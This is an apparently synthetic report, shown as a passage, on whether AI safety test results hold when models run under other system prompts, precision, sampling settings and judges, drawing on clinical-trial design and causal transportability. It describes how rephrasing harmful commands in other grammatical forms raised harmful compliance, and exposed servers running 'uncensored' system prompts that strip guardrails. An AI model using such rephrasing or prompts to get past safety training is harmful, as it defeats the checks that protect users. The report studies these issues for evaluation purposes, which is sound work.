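# External validity of AI safety tests when models are run differently from how they were tested

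## How a safety test is run, and how people run the same model

A safety test of a language model measures how often the model gives responses that the testers count as unsafe. The testers may work for the company that built the model, an outside evaluator or a university. They run the model under one set of conditions and usually report a percentage. Other people then run the same model under their own conditions, and the percentage may not hold there. A result's external validity is the extent to which it holds outside the conditions of the study. The term is several decades older than language models and comes from research on people, where a treatment that works in a trial may fail in an ordinary clinic.

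A company may offer a model in its own chat product and also publish it for download. One person types into the chat product, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I put over the fence to make it stop?" Another person types the same words into a program on her laptop that runs a compressed copy of the model. She has already told the model to answer every question directly and leave out warnings, and she has raised a setting called temperature because she likes less predictable prose.

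Both people use the same weights, the billions of numbers learned in training that determine how probable each next word is. The copies differ in precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. The laptop copy may use four bits and the copy on the company's servers sixteen. Each copy has a system prompt, instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. Sampling is the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities, and its temperature setting makes unlikely words more or less probable. The chat product probably has external filters, separate programs that check requests and responses and can block them. It may also have a scaffold, software that calls the model repeatedly, splits tasks or gives it tools such as web search.

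A model's configuration is everything that determines how it runs, apart from the user's request. The two people sent the same request to the same model in different configurations, so the results of a test in the first configuration may not hold in the second.

### The steps of a test

Testers collect a set of requests, fix a configuration, generate one or more responses to each request, and have a judge label every response. The judge is often another language model (an "LLM judge"), because human labeling is slow and expensive. Testers then report either a failure rate, which is the share of responses labeled unsafe under the stated judging procedure, or a refusal rate, which is the share of requests that the model declines.

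In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) followed these steps with sixteen downloadable models from eight families to test whether the grammar of a harmful request affects refusal. Their requests came from JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful prompts, all of them commands. A language model rewrote each command in seven other grammatical forms, such as a past-tense question or a conditional sentence. Each model responded ten times to every version, with each response cut off at 300 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A response counted as a failure if WildGuard, a model built to recognise harmful content, classed it as both compliant and harmful.

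The second condition matters because a model can comply without doing harm. In a side experiment, the researchers weakened one internal signal in a small model, Gemma-2 2B, and asked it for a blog post in favour of killing everyone over fifty. The model wrote a post lamenting the lost wisdom of old people. Such a response would lower the refusal rate without raising the failure rate.

The researchers also labelled 120 responses by hand, and their labels matched WildGuard's on 91.7% of them. In nine of the ten disagreements, WildGuard had labelled the response a refusal and the human had labelled it compliance, so the published failure rates are, if anything, somewhat low.

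Their headline figure is the share of requests for which at least one of the ten responses failed. This choice has a large effect on the percentage. If a request draws a harmful response on 5% of single tries, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For Gemma-2 2B, the gap between commands and the worst grammatical form was 60 percentage points with ten sampled tries, but 24 points when the model always chose the most likely next word. The first figure is closer to what an attacker who keeps trying would face, and the second to a single request at the most predictable setting.

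The sampling settings and system prompts differed between model families. Klerings and colleagues used the values each developer recommends, or a default where the developer recommends none. In the table, top-k limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely words, and top-p to the most likely words that together reach a given probability. A dash means the paper lists no value.

| Model family | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | System prompt |
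|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | – | None |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | Gives the model's name and maker, and calls it helpful |
| Gemma-3 | – | 0.95 | 64 | Calls the model a helpful assistant |
| Olmo-3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | – | None |
| Apertus | 0.8 | 0.90 | – | None |
| DeepSeek | 0.7 | 0.95 | – | None |
| Tulu-3 | 0.6 | 0.90 | – | Gives the model's name and maker, and calls it helpful and harmless |
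| Default | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50 | None |

This is a reasonable way to compare models as their makers suggest running them, but it does not separate the effect of a system prompt from the effect of training. Of the sixteen models, Tulu-3 70B showed the smallest gap between grammatical forms, and Tulu-3 was the only family whose system prompt contained the word "harmless". Someone who downloads the model and deletes that prompt cannot tell from the result how much protection they have removed.

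Testers use different sampling settings. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) collected one response per request at temperature 0, where a model picks the most likely next word. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), which studied whether models write secure programs, took five samples per task. These different methods would give different percentages for the same model.

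### External validity and three related terms

In their 1963 work on experimental design, Donald Campbell and Julian Stanley asked which populations, settings, treatment variables and measurement variables an effect generalizes to (quoted in Pearl and Bareinboim, *External Validity*, 2014). Each of the four has a counterpart in a safety test. The population is the mix of requests and the people who write them. The setting is the configuration. The treatment is whatever the testers vary on purpose, such as the grammar of the request or an extra round of safety training. The measurement is the judge and its definition of failure.

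Pearl and Bareinboim also cite a narrower definition by the economist Charles Manski, under which an experiment has external validity if the treated group's outcomes have the same distribution as outcomes under the actual programme. Few safety tests could meet that standard for a chat product, because most or all of the test requests are harmful, while most requests from ordinary users are not. Campbell and Stanley's question allows partial answers. For example, a model that fails 10% of the time in a test may fail 3% of the time in another setting, yet the safer of two models may be the same in both.

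Internal validity is the extent to which a study supports its conclusion under its own conditions. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* follows the usual practice of discussing it separately from external validity. For internal validity, the paper reports holding the model version, sampling settings and number of samples constant within each comparison. For external validity, it notes that its tasks are single functions, which may not represent work on a whole code repository, and that results for one proprietary model may not extend to others. Constant settings let testers attribute a difference to the thing they varied, but leave every other configuration unmeasured, so a test with excellent internal validity can provide little information about how the model behaves when someone runs it on a laptop.

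Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated in the same configuration. Sampling makes responses vary from run to run, and using few requests adds to the uncertainty. If 5 of 100 responses fail, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying failure rate is roughly 2% to 11%. If a second tester uses a different system prompt and finds a 9% failure rate, the difference may therefore be due to chance rather than the prompt.

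Measurement validity is the extent to which a score measures what it is meant to measure, in this case safety. When Klerings and colleagues rephrased commands in the other grammatical form that most often drew harmful responses, the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose by between 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) and 71 percentage points (Apertus 8B). A low score on a test made up of commands therefore partly reflects how the model reacts to commands.

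*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) sets three requirements for these evaluations. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent those in deployment, and passing must be evidence that the model has an underlying safety property rather than that it has learned to pass. As worded, the second requirement concerns only the inputs, so a tester could satisfy it by running a representative sample of requests with a system prompt that no user has.

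### The judge as a source of error

Measurement problems can be large, and they are easy to mistake for a change in the model. Zhang gave six models 400 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and stored the responses. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labelled the same stored responses under twelve wordings of its instructions, all of which defined harm as specific and actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate was 13.3% under one wording and 37.5% under another.

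Some of the differences between the instructions were deliberate. Half of the instructions told the judge to assess each claim in a response separately, and the other half asked for one overall verdict. Half also gave the judge the role of an experienced expert. These choices mattered less than the phrasing. Two versions with the same structure and the same kind of role gave DeepSeek V3 results of 13.3% and 33.3%. Their wording differed in small ways. For example, one described the judge as an expert in AI safety assessment and the other as a "seasoned content safety specialist".

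The ranking of the models was more stable than the percentages. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve wordings, but GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and safer under another (15.0% against 16.8%). The effect of wording also varied widely by topic. The rate moved by 39.6 points between wordings for copyright requests, perhaps because people disagree about when a paraphrase does harm, but by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. For readers concerned mainly with weapons, the judge's phrasing is therefore less of a problem than the headline figure implies.

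Because Zhang had no human labels to compare with the judge's, the paper concludes that such benchmarks are under-specified but does not say which wording is right. Two failure rates are therefore comparable only if the same judge produced both under the same instructions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, treats the limits of LLM judges and sensitivity to prompt wording as parts of the general problem of benchmark validity.

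### Who runs models, and what they can change

According to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), most safety evaluations test the model alone on isolated prompts and responses, without the interface or context in which it is deployed. How much these tests differ from ordinary use depends on how people access the model.

Chat products have the most users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users across the company's products. Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed 1 billion monthly users.

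Software developers reach models through programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. Rijo puts Google's API traffic at nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier. In the first quarter of 2026, 32% of professional developers were adding AI functions to applications, according to SlashData, a firm that surveys developers. Each of them may choose a configuration for thousands of users who never see it. In a May 2026 survey of 1,494 such developers by SlashData and Mozilla, 79% used open models, whose weights anyone can download, and 71% used closed ones. Among users of closed models, 63% had them in production, compared with 51% among users of open models. Many companies host open models and sell access to them, so developers who use an open model may not run it themselves.

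There is less evidence about local use. Ollama is a program that downloads and runs an open model with one command. The company counts 8.9 million developers a month, twice the January number, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. The count may include people who use Ollama's cloud service. Statistics from hosting services don't measure local use. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* questions a reported fall in the use of small models because the data came from OpenRouter, which passes requests to hosted models, while developers design small models to run on ordinary computers. Weekly users, tokens and developers are different units, so nobody can turn these figures into shares of all use.

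The settings open to each group vary between products, but the usual position is this:

| Part of the configuration | Chat product user | Developer using an API | Person running a local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Picks from a short menu | Picks from the provider's list | Any published weights, including versions that others have retrained |
| Precision | No control | The host decides | Free choice, within the computer's memory |
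| System prompt | Can often add standing instructions to the company's own | Writes it | Writes it |
| Sampling | Rarely any control | Usually temperature and top-p, though some providers lock them for some models | Free choice |
| Scaffold | Can switch some built-in tools on or off | Builds it | Builds it |
| External filters | No control | Can add filters, and seldom remove the provider's | None unless the user installs them |

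*Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning firm Censys, found 175,108 machines over 293 days on which Ollama was open to connections from the internet. Among the model copies whose precision the researchers could observe, 72% used four-bit formats and 19% used 16-bit formats, so a safety test at 16 bits would have matched the precision of fewer than one in five. Nearly half of the machines offered models that could call tools. At least 201 machines, or about one in 870, had a standard "uncensored" system prompt meant to remove the model's safety guardrails. The true number may be higher, because the scan detected only prompts that machines returned when queried. The scan also missed typical private users, since Ollama by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on.

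## Explanatory and pragmatic trials, and what the distinction says about safety tests

When a treatment works in a trial but disappoints in ordinary clinics, the trial may have been a good one designed for another purpose. Two French statisticians, Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch, made this argument in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* (1967). They held that researchers run trials for two very different reasons, to understand how a treatment works (the "explanatory" attitude) or to decide which treatment to use (the "pragmatic" attitude). They thought most trials were badly formulated because nobody had chosen between the two.

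### One drug and two possible control groups

Their example is an imaginary cancer trial. Some patients receive radiotherapy alone. The others spend 30 days taking a drug that may make the tumour more sensitive to radiation, and start radiotherapy on day 31. The researchers have to decide when the first group should start radiotherapy.

In an explanatory trial, the control group also starts on day 31. Both groups wait equally long and differ only in the drug, so a difference in outcome beyond chance must come from the drug. No clinic would treat patients this way, since the control group waits a month without any benefit. In a pragmatic trial, the control group starts at once, as it would in a clinic. The researchers compare two courses of treatment, including the delay. They learn which course is better, but not how much the drug helped or how much the delay hurt.

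The two designs can lead to different conclusions about the same drug, both of them correct. Suppose 50% of patients survive with immediate radiotherapy, 40% with delayed radiotherapy, and 46% with the drug followed by radiotherapy. The explanatory trial compares 46% with 40% and shows that the drug works. The pragmatic trial compares 46% with 50% and shows that doctors should not use it.

A trial with one control group can sometimes show both whether the drug works and whether it is worth delaying radiotherapy for. Suppose delay can only do harm. The drug must work if giving it before radiotherapy beats immediate radiotherapy, and it is not worth waiting for if it adds nothing to delayed radiotherapy. Otherwise the researchers need a third group. *The differences and overlaps between ‘explanatory’ and ‘pragmatic’ controlled trials* (Glasziou, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) points out that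 a trial with both control groups, immediate and delayed radiotherapy, answers both questions.

A company faces the same choice when it has given a model extra safety training and also written a new system prompt for it. An explanatory test would run the old and new weights with the same prompt and sampling settings. A pragmatic test would compare the old product as users have it with the new product as they will get it. If the new product fails less often in the pragmatic test, the company knows that it is safer, but not whether the improvement came from the weights or the prompt.

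### Fitting the patients to the treatment

Schwartz and Lellouch also distinguished the two kinds of trial by where the design starts. In an explanatory trial, researchers define the treatments strictly and then pick patients who are likely to show a difference between them. In a pragmatic trial, they start with the patients whom the decision concerns and leave the treatments as loosely defined as they are in practice. Refusal benchmarks select requests the way explanatory trials select patients. They use harmful requests because a model given only harmless ones would have no chance to fail.

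Zwarenstein (2016), in *'Pragmatic' and 'explanatory' attitudes to randomized trials*, describes how this difference affects the rest of a trial's design. Researchers with an explanatory aim may exclude people who forget their pills, give the control group a placebo to cancel the effect of belief, and measure something close to the treatment's mechanism, such as a blood value. Researchers with a pragmatic aim include forgetful patients, usually do without a placebo, and count outcomes such as deaths. They also analyze patients who stop treatment as members of their original group, because patients also stop treatment in ordinary care. This intention-to-treat analysis has since become the norm for explanatory trials too.

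Zwarenstein compares two trials, both reported in 1986, of the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase at the same dose. The more explanatory one, ISAM, enrolled about 1,700 heart-attack patients in specialist hospitals, excluded those over 75 and those who arrived more than six hours after their first symptoms, and used a placebo. It found no statistically significant difference in deaths. The more pragmatic one, GISSI, enrolled 11,806 patients in over 90% of Italy's coronary care units. It accepted patients up to twelve hours after their first symptoms and did not use a placebo. After 21 days, 10.7% of treated patients had died, compared with 13% of controls.

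The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the pragmatic design. GISSI was also seven times as large as ISAM, and a trial of ISAM's size would miss a difference of 2.3 percentage points more often than not, whatever its design. Only 37% of the heart-attack patients admitted to GISSI's hospitals entered the trial, mainly because many of the others had arrived too late.

A related distinction is between efficacy, a treatment's benefit under ideal conditions, and effectiveness, its benefit under usual ones. (In 1972 the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane used "effectiveness" for roughly what researchers now call efficacy.) An external filter's efficacy is the share of dangerous replies it stops when it is switched on and receives the kind of text its developers expected. Its effectiveness is the share it stops across all deployments, including those where somebody has removed the filter.

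Schwartz and Lellouch also concluded that a pragmatic trial needs less than half the usual number of patients if it only has to avoid recommending the worse treatment. Trialists appear never to have adopted this idea. The trial can ignore other errors because, if two treatments are equally good, it does not matter which one a doctor picks. Someone choosing between two models for the same job could reduce the number of tests in the same way. The reduction does not apply when someone must show that a failure rate is below a fixed limit.

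### Scoring a design domain by domain

Few trials are wholly explanatory or wholly pragmatic. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) therefore gives researchers nine domains of trial design to score separately, from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). Researchers first state the purpose of their trial, then score the design, then change whatever does not suit the purpose. A high score does not mean a trial is better. The tool covers only how well results apply elsewhere, so researchers need other tools to check internal validity.

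For example, Loudon and colleagues give a trial of treatments for Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face, a 2 for eligibility because a hospital specialist had to confirm that each patient qualified, whereas a family doctor usually diagnoses the condition. They give the trial a 1 for its primary outcome because three experts graded photographs of the patients' faces, which is not how patients' own doctors usually assess recovery.

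Each score depends on where people will use the results. A trial in a country's most specialised intensive care units has a pragmatic setting if the results are meant for those units, and a more explanatory one if they are meant for all intensive care units.

PRECIS-2 has no version for language models, so the table below uses questions adapted for safety tests. The adaptation and the scores are this report's own, and another rater could reasonably dispute them. The scores are for two imaginary tests meant to inform a decision about a company's chat product. In the refusal benchmark, testers send a few hundred harmful requests through the API, once each, with no system prompt and at temperature 0, and an LLM judge labels the replies. In the traffic test, testers draw a random sample from a month of the product's real conversations, and the same judge labels the replies.

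| PRECIS-2 domain | Counterpart in a safety test | Refusal benchmark | Traffic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Who asks, and do their requests resemble those in the target setting? | 1: harmful requests only, and no users | 4: real users, except those who opted out of data sharing |
| Recruitment | How did the testers obtain the requests? | 1: researchers wrote them | 5: users sent them in the course of ordinary use |
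| Setting | In which configuration did the model run? | 2: same weights, other prompt and sampling | 5: the product itself |
| Organisation | Which filters, tools and staff surrounded the model? | 1: none | 5: the usual ones |
| Flexibility (delivery) | How strictly did the testers hold the configuration fixed? | 1: one configuration throughout | 5: it changed whenever the company changed it |
| Flexibility (adherence) | How freely could users behave? | 1: one scripted message | 5: they could rephrase, argue or leave |
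| Follow-up | How much did the testers observe beyond ordinary records? | Blank: there is no user to follow | 5: stored conversations only |
| Primary outcome | How much does the outcome matter to the people affected? | 2: a label on a text that no user received | 3: a label on a reply that somebody received |
| Primary analysis | Whose results did the testers leave out? | 5: nobody's | 3: conversations the judge could not process, such as those with images |

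The traffic test scores only 3 for its primary outcome, because a judge's label is an indirect measure of harm to a person. Its scores also hold only for the chat product. They would drop to 1 or 2 for setting and organisation if the test were used as evidence about a four-bit copy on a private laptop. The benchmark would do better on organisation, because it was run without filters and the laptop copy has none either.

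Combining the nine scores into one would hide such differences. In *How Pragmatic Are Sarcopenia Intervention Studies?*, a review of 54 trials of treatments for age-related muscle loss, the overall average was 2.93, close to the middle of the scale, but the trials averaged 3.86 on organisation and 2.28 on eligibility. *Facing the Realities of Pragmatic Design Choices in Environmental Health Studies* notes that no convention exists for summarising the nine scores.

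A trial's label is not much better than its total score as a guide to how pragmatic the trial is. *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism* scored cancer-treatment trials labelled "pragmatic" and found a median of 3.13 per domain. Safety tests with "real-world" in their titles should be scored in the same way.

### A model alone and a person using it

The benchmark in the table does not involve a user, and a randomised study of medical advice suggests how much that can matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions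 that might explain the symptoms.

Each participant read one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups chatted with a model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

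When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at identifying conditions, with the control group having 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one.

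In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so some of the information was lost before participants had to judge anything. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message left out necessary details. The rest of the information was lost afterwards, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct, and participants were poor at picking the right ones. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

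Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models' scores on matching medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how participants did, and in several cases the models scored above 80% while participants scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models acting as patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than the human participants did.

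The three models are now several generations old, and better ones may prompt users for the missing details. The participants were healthy people working from a script, so in PRECIS-2 terms the study was pragmatic in how people behaved in the conversation but explanatory in who they were. *SymptomAI* (2026) moved closer to ordinary use by recruiting 13,917 people through the Fitbit health app and randomly assigning them to five versions of a symptom checker. All five used a language model, so the trial cannot show whether people do better with such an assistant than without one.

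*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a standard of 33 guidelines, several of them on external validity. Under these guidelines, researchers should define the population by its expertise in the subject and its experience with AI, describe the setting, and state when readers should not extrapolate. They should also state in the abstract whether the trial concerns efficacy or effectiveness. The paper advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

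It also supplies a template for claims, which includes the population, the kind of AI access, the effect, the comparison and the period. Under this template, any broader claim needs more evidence. In this form, the main finding of Bean and colleagues is that among UK adults working through written scenarios in autumn 2024, access to one of three models lowered the odds of naming a relevant condition, compared with using their usual sources. The guidelines cover only trials with human participants, and nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

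### Should safety tests be more pragmatic?

Schwartz and Lellouch thought that researchers often ran explanatory trials by default when pragmatic ones would have been easier to justify. A similar argument can be made that more safety tests should be pragmatic. Its premises are that people use test results to decide whether to release or adopt a model, that a good decision depends on how the model will behave where it is going to run, and that tests under controlled conditions are a poor guide to that behaviour.

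The premise about decisions is true of many tests, but not all. Klerings and colleagues wanted to know whether grammar affects refusal, so they had to keep the rest of each model's configuration fixed. A developer trying to repair a fault has to do the same.

The study by Bean and colleagues supports the premise that controlled tests are a poor guide, but the premise is easy to overstate. An earlier study had reported that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. That study required a one-letter answer and forbade clarifying questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested other models to see how much this format contributed to the errors. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to give a letter,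 and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words.

They then ran the earlier study's own 60 cases through six models, and the advantage of realism disappeared. With messages in a patient's style and free answers, the models were right 78.7% of the time, compared with 81.8% in the exam format. They did best, at 84.4%, with a patient's message and a one-letter answer. On the four clearest emergencies, they recommended too little urgency in 17% of exam-format answers and 50% of free ones. Realistic answers can also be harder to judge. All of those free answers advised the patient to be seen the same day, but the judges had to place that advice on a scale that offered "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now". The results of a controlled test can therefore be badly wrong about ordinary use, but we can't correct them by assuming that realism always raises or always lowers the score.

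The argument also assumes that pragmatic tests would be a better guide with a practical amount of testing. Ordinary use contains few dangerous requests. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains one, and the model fails on 5% of these. The model would then fail in about one conversation in 200,000. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would probably contain no failures, and testers could then say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000, which is six times the true rate. Yet if each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users had one conversation a week, there would be about 6,000 failures every week.

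Testers can reduce the problem by using a classifier to pick out suspicious conversations, studying those closely and weighting the results to represent all conversations. Glasziou and colleagues describe a similar compromise in medicine, where a cholesterol trial with 9,000 patients included a detailed study of the neck arteries of 400. Testers still learn little about dangerous requests that the classifier misses, and outside evaluators seldom have access to the conversations. But ordinary traffic is the right place to look for failures that don't require a dangerous request, such as those in the Oxford study, whose participants only wanted to know whether to see a doctor.

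Attackers raise a different difficulty, because they can choose their configuration. The average failure rate weights each configuration by its share of use, but an attacker can pick the one with the highest failure rate among those they can reach, however rarely it is used. Among the exposed machines that SentinelLABS and Censys scanned, about one in 870 had a standard "uncensored" system prompt. If a model failed on 90% of harmful requests with that prompt and on 1% without it (both rates are invented), the average failure rate over machines would be 1.1%, but an attacker who chose a machine with that prompt would get a failure rate of 90%.

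The figure that matters depends on the harm. Bad medical advice does damage in proportion to the number of people who receive it, so the average is informative. With instructions for a weapon, one success may be enough. This is an objection to averaging over all users, but the pragmatic attitude does not require such an average. Schwartz and Lellouch wanted trials to use patients from the class to which the results would apply. If the decision concerns attackers, they are that class, and a pragmatic test would give skilled people the access, time and number of attempts that real attackers have.

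Adversarial stress tests, in which people or programs search for inputs and settings that make a model fail, are neither clearly explanatory nor clearly pragmatic. They would score low on eligibility, because the testers pick requests that are likely to cause failures, and high on flexibility, because the attackers can do what they like. Their purpose is to find out whether a failure is possible, rather than to isolate a cause or estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. One successful attack shows that failure is possible in the configuration tested. Sampling error aside, the highest failure rate the testers find is a lower limit for the worst case. If they find no failures, they have shown only that these testers, with this much effort, could not produce one.

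The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a pragmatic result does not show why a failure occurs, and so goes out of date quickly. This did not matter much for GISSI, because streptokinase stays the same from year to year, but a company can rewrite a system prompt overnight. If 1% of sampled replies failed in March and the company changed both the prompt and the filter in April, nobody can predict May's failure rate from the March figure. An explanatory result may last longer. Klerings and colleagues found that rephrasing commands raised failures in all sixteen of their models, which is some reason to expect the same in another model.

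Testers can repeat a pragmatic test after every change and add the third group from the radiotherapy example. In medicine, adding that group requires more patients, some of whom must wait a month for no benefit to themselves. A company can send the same recorded request to its product as shipped, to the product without its system prompt and to the product without its filter, and see which part prevented the failure. The extra runs mostly require computing time, and deployment simulation (regenerating replies to recorded conversations with a new model) is practical for the same reason. This advantage over medicine is much smaller when testers also want to measure the user's behaviour. A person can meet a medical scenario for the first time only once, so every added group needs new participants.

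## Transportability: when a result may be carried to another setting

PRECIS-2 scores show how far a test's conditions are from ordinary use, but not whether researchers can correct the result for the difference. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, two computer scientists, developed a theory of transportability to answer that question. In their 2014 paper, they observe that most writing on external validity lists "threats", meaning explanations of what may go wrong when someone applies a result elsewhere. They set out instead to state "licensing assumptions", conditions that, if true, would justify carrying the result over.

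They also suggest why authors rarely state such assumptions in print. Listing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites critics to think of cases where it fails. Assumptions also need a formal language for describing how two settings differ, whereas threats need only plain English. In a safety report, "results may not hold under other system prompts" is a threat. The matching assumption would be "for each type of request, the failure rate is the same under the customer's system prompt as under ours". The assumption is more useful to readers because they can dispute or test it.

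### Interventions and selection diagrams

The formal language starts from causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. Each variable has a mechanism, a function that sets its value from the variables with arrows into it and from unmeasured background factors. The notation do(x) stands for an intervention that sets the variable X to the value x. In the mathematical model, the intervention replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

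P(y|do(x)) is the probability of outcome y when someone sets X to x, while P(y|x) is the probability of y among cases where X happened to equal x. The two can differ greatly. SentinelLABS and Censys found exposed machines with an "uncensored" system prompt. The failure rate on those machines would be P(y|x), and it would reflect both the prompt and the people who choose such prompts, who may also ask for more dangerous things. Testers who add the same prompt to a fixed set of requests measure P(y|do(x)).

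A selection diagram is a causal diagram that two settings share, with added marks. Each mark, written S, has an arrow to a variable whose mechanism or background factors may differ between the settings. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both, and an author has to defend each such assumption. Someone who marks every variable makes no assumption that any mechanism is the same, so an experiment in one setting doesn't help with the other.

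Pearl and Bareinboim consider two settings, one where researchers can run experiments and a second where they can only observe. An effect is transportable if, in every model that fits the causal diagram, the data from both settings determine the effect's value in the second.

### Los Angeles and New York

Their three examples all begin with a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment x on an outcome y. The researchers want to know the effect in New York, where they cannot run a trial. An asterisk marks probabilities in New York.

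In the first example, New Yorkers are older on average, and z is age. The only mark in the diagram is on age, so the effect at any given age is the same in both cities. The formula is:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The researchers take the result for each age group in Los Angeles, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the products. Demographers have reweighted figures this way for about a century. The diagram justifies the method here because it has no mark on the outcome.

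In the second example, nobody has recorded age, and z is language proficiency. Proficiency affects neither the treatment nor the outcome, but it rises with age, and age affects how people respond. Suppose the two cities have the same age distribution, and New Yorkers simply learn the language earlier. Their proficiency scores will differ from those in Los Angeles, but the effect of the treatment will not:

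P*(y|do(x)) = P(y|do(x))

Reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error, because a New Yorker with a given score is younger than an Angeleno with the same score and so may respond differently. If the age distributions did differ, however, the unadjusted result could also be wrong. Data on treatment, outcome and proficiency are not enough to tell which case holds, so choosing the formula requires other knowledge.

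In the third example, z is a biomarker such as cholesterol. The drug changes the biomarker, the biomarker affects the disease, and the drug also affects the disease directly. The mark is on the biomarker, because the drug moves it by a different amount in New York:

P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P*(z|x)

The weights are now the shares of each biomarker level among New Yorkers who take the drug. This requires that no hidden factor influences both who takes the drug and their biomarker level. If one does, the researchers need a second experiment in New York, though it can stop at the biomarker and need not wait for the disease. (Using a compressed model's general output quality as a stand-in for its safety relies on a similar intermediate measure.)

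Pearl and Bareinboim's Theorem 1 covers such cases in general. Researchers write down the effect they want in the second setting, then rewrite it using the do-calculus, a set of three rules for when one may drop an observation, drop an intervention or exchange one for the other. The effect is transportable if they can reach an expression in which no term contains both an intervention and a mark. Terms without a mark come from the experiment in the first setting, and terms without an intervention come from observing the second. The average effect of a treatment is transportable only if such a rewriting exists.

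*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, a companion paper by Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), gives the smallest case in which a result cannot be transported. A hidden factor affects both who takes the treatment and how they fare, and a mark on the outcome shows that the two cities may differ in what produces it. The proof describes two imaginary worlds. In both, a trial in the first city finds the outcome in half of the people, with or without the treatment, and observers in the second city see the outcome in everyone. All other permitted measurements are also the same in both worlds. But if the treatment were assigned in the second city, the outcome would occur in half of the people in one world and in everyone in the other. A researcher could not tell which world she is in by collecting more data of the same kind.

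### Types of request and topic labels

In a safety test, let x be the configuration, y an unsafe response and z the type of request. Testers choose the configuration themselves, so they measure P(y|do(x), z), the failure rate on each type. If a company runs exactly the tested configuration and only the mix of requests differs, the diagram has a single mark, on the type of request, as in the age example. The company can then multiply the failure rate on each type by that type's share of its product's traffic and add up the results.

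The calculation is right only if the types capture everything about the requests that both affects failure and differs between the two settings. Topic labels such as "chemistry" often don't, because they are poor proxies for the asker's intent. A model has no direct access to intent, but intent shapes the wording of a request and the details it asks for, and these affect the model's response.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of requests in both the test and the product are malicious. The model fails on 10% of malicious requests and 0.1% of all others, so the true failure rate is 1.09% in both settings. The test's labelling program labels 18% of requests as chemistry, and half of those are malicious. The failure rate is 5.05% on chemistry requests and 0.22% on the rest. The product uses a different labelling program, which labels the same malicious requests as chemistry but also many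 more of the others, so 45% of all requests get that label. Reweighting the test's failure rates by the product's labels gives 0.45 × 5.05% + 0.55 × 0.22%, or about 2.4%. This is more than twice the true rate, which the test result would have matched without reweighting.

Labels can also fail even when the labelling program stays the same. If most of the product's users are students, perhaps only 5% of its chemistry requests come from people who mean harm. The failure rate on chemistry requests would then be about 0.6%, so the formula should not use the test's 5.05%.

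The company can check for this by sending 300 of the product's own chemistry requests to the configuration it tested. It should see about 15 failures if the test's rate applies and about two if the students' rate does. A count clearly different from 15 would show that the label is too coarse to reweight by.

### A changed mix and a changed configuration

In the next example, also invented, the request types do capture everything relevant. Testers use equal numbers of ordinary, borderline and dangerous requests, but the target setting has very few borderline or dangerous ones. The final column gives the failure rates with a different system prompt and a higher temperature.

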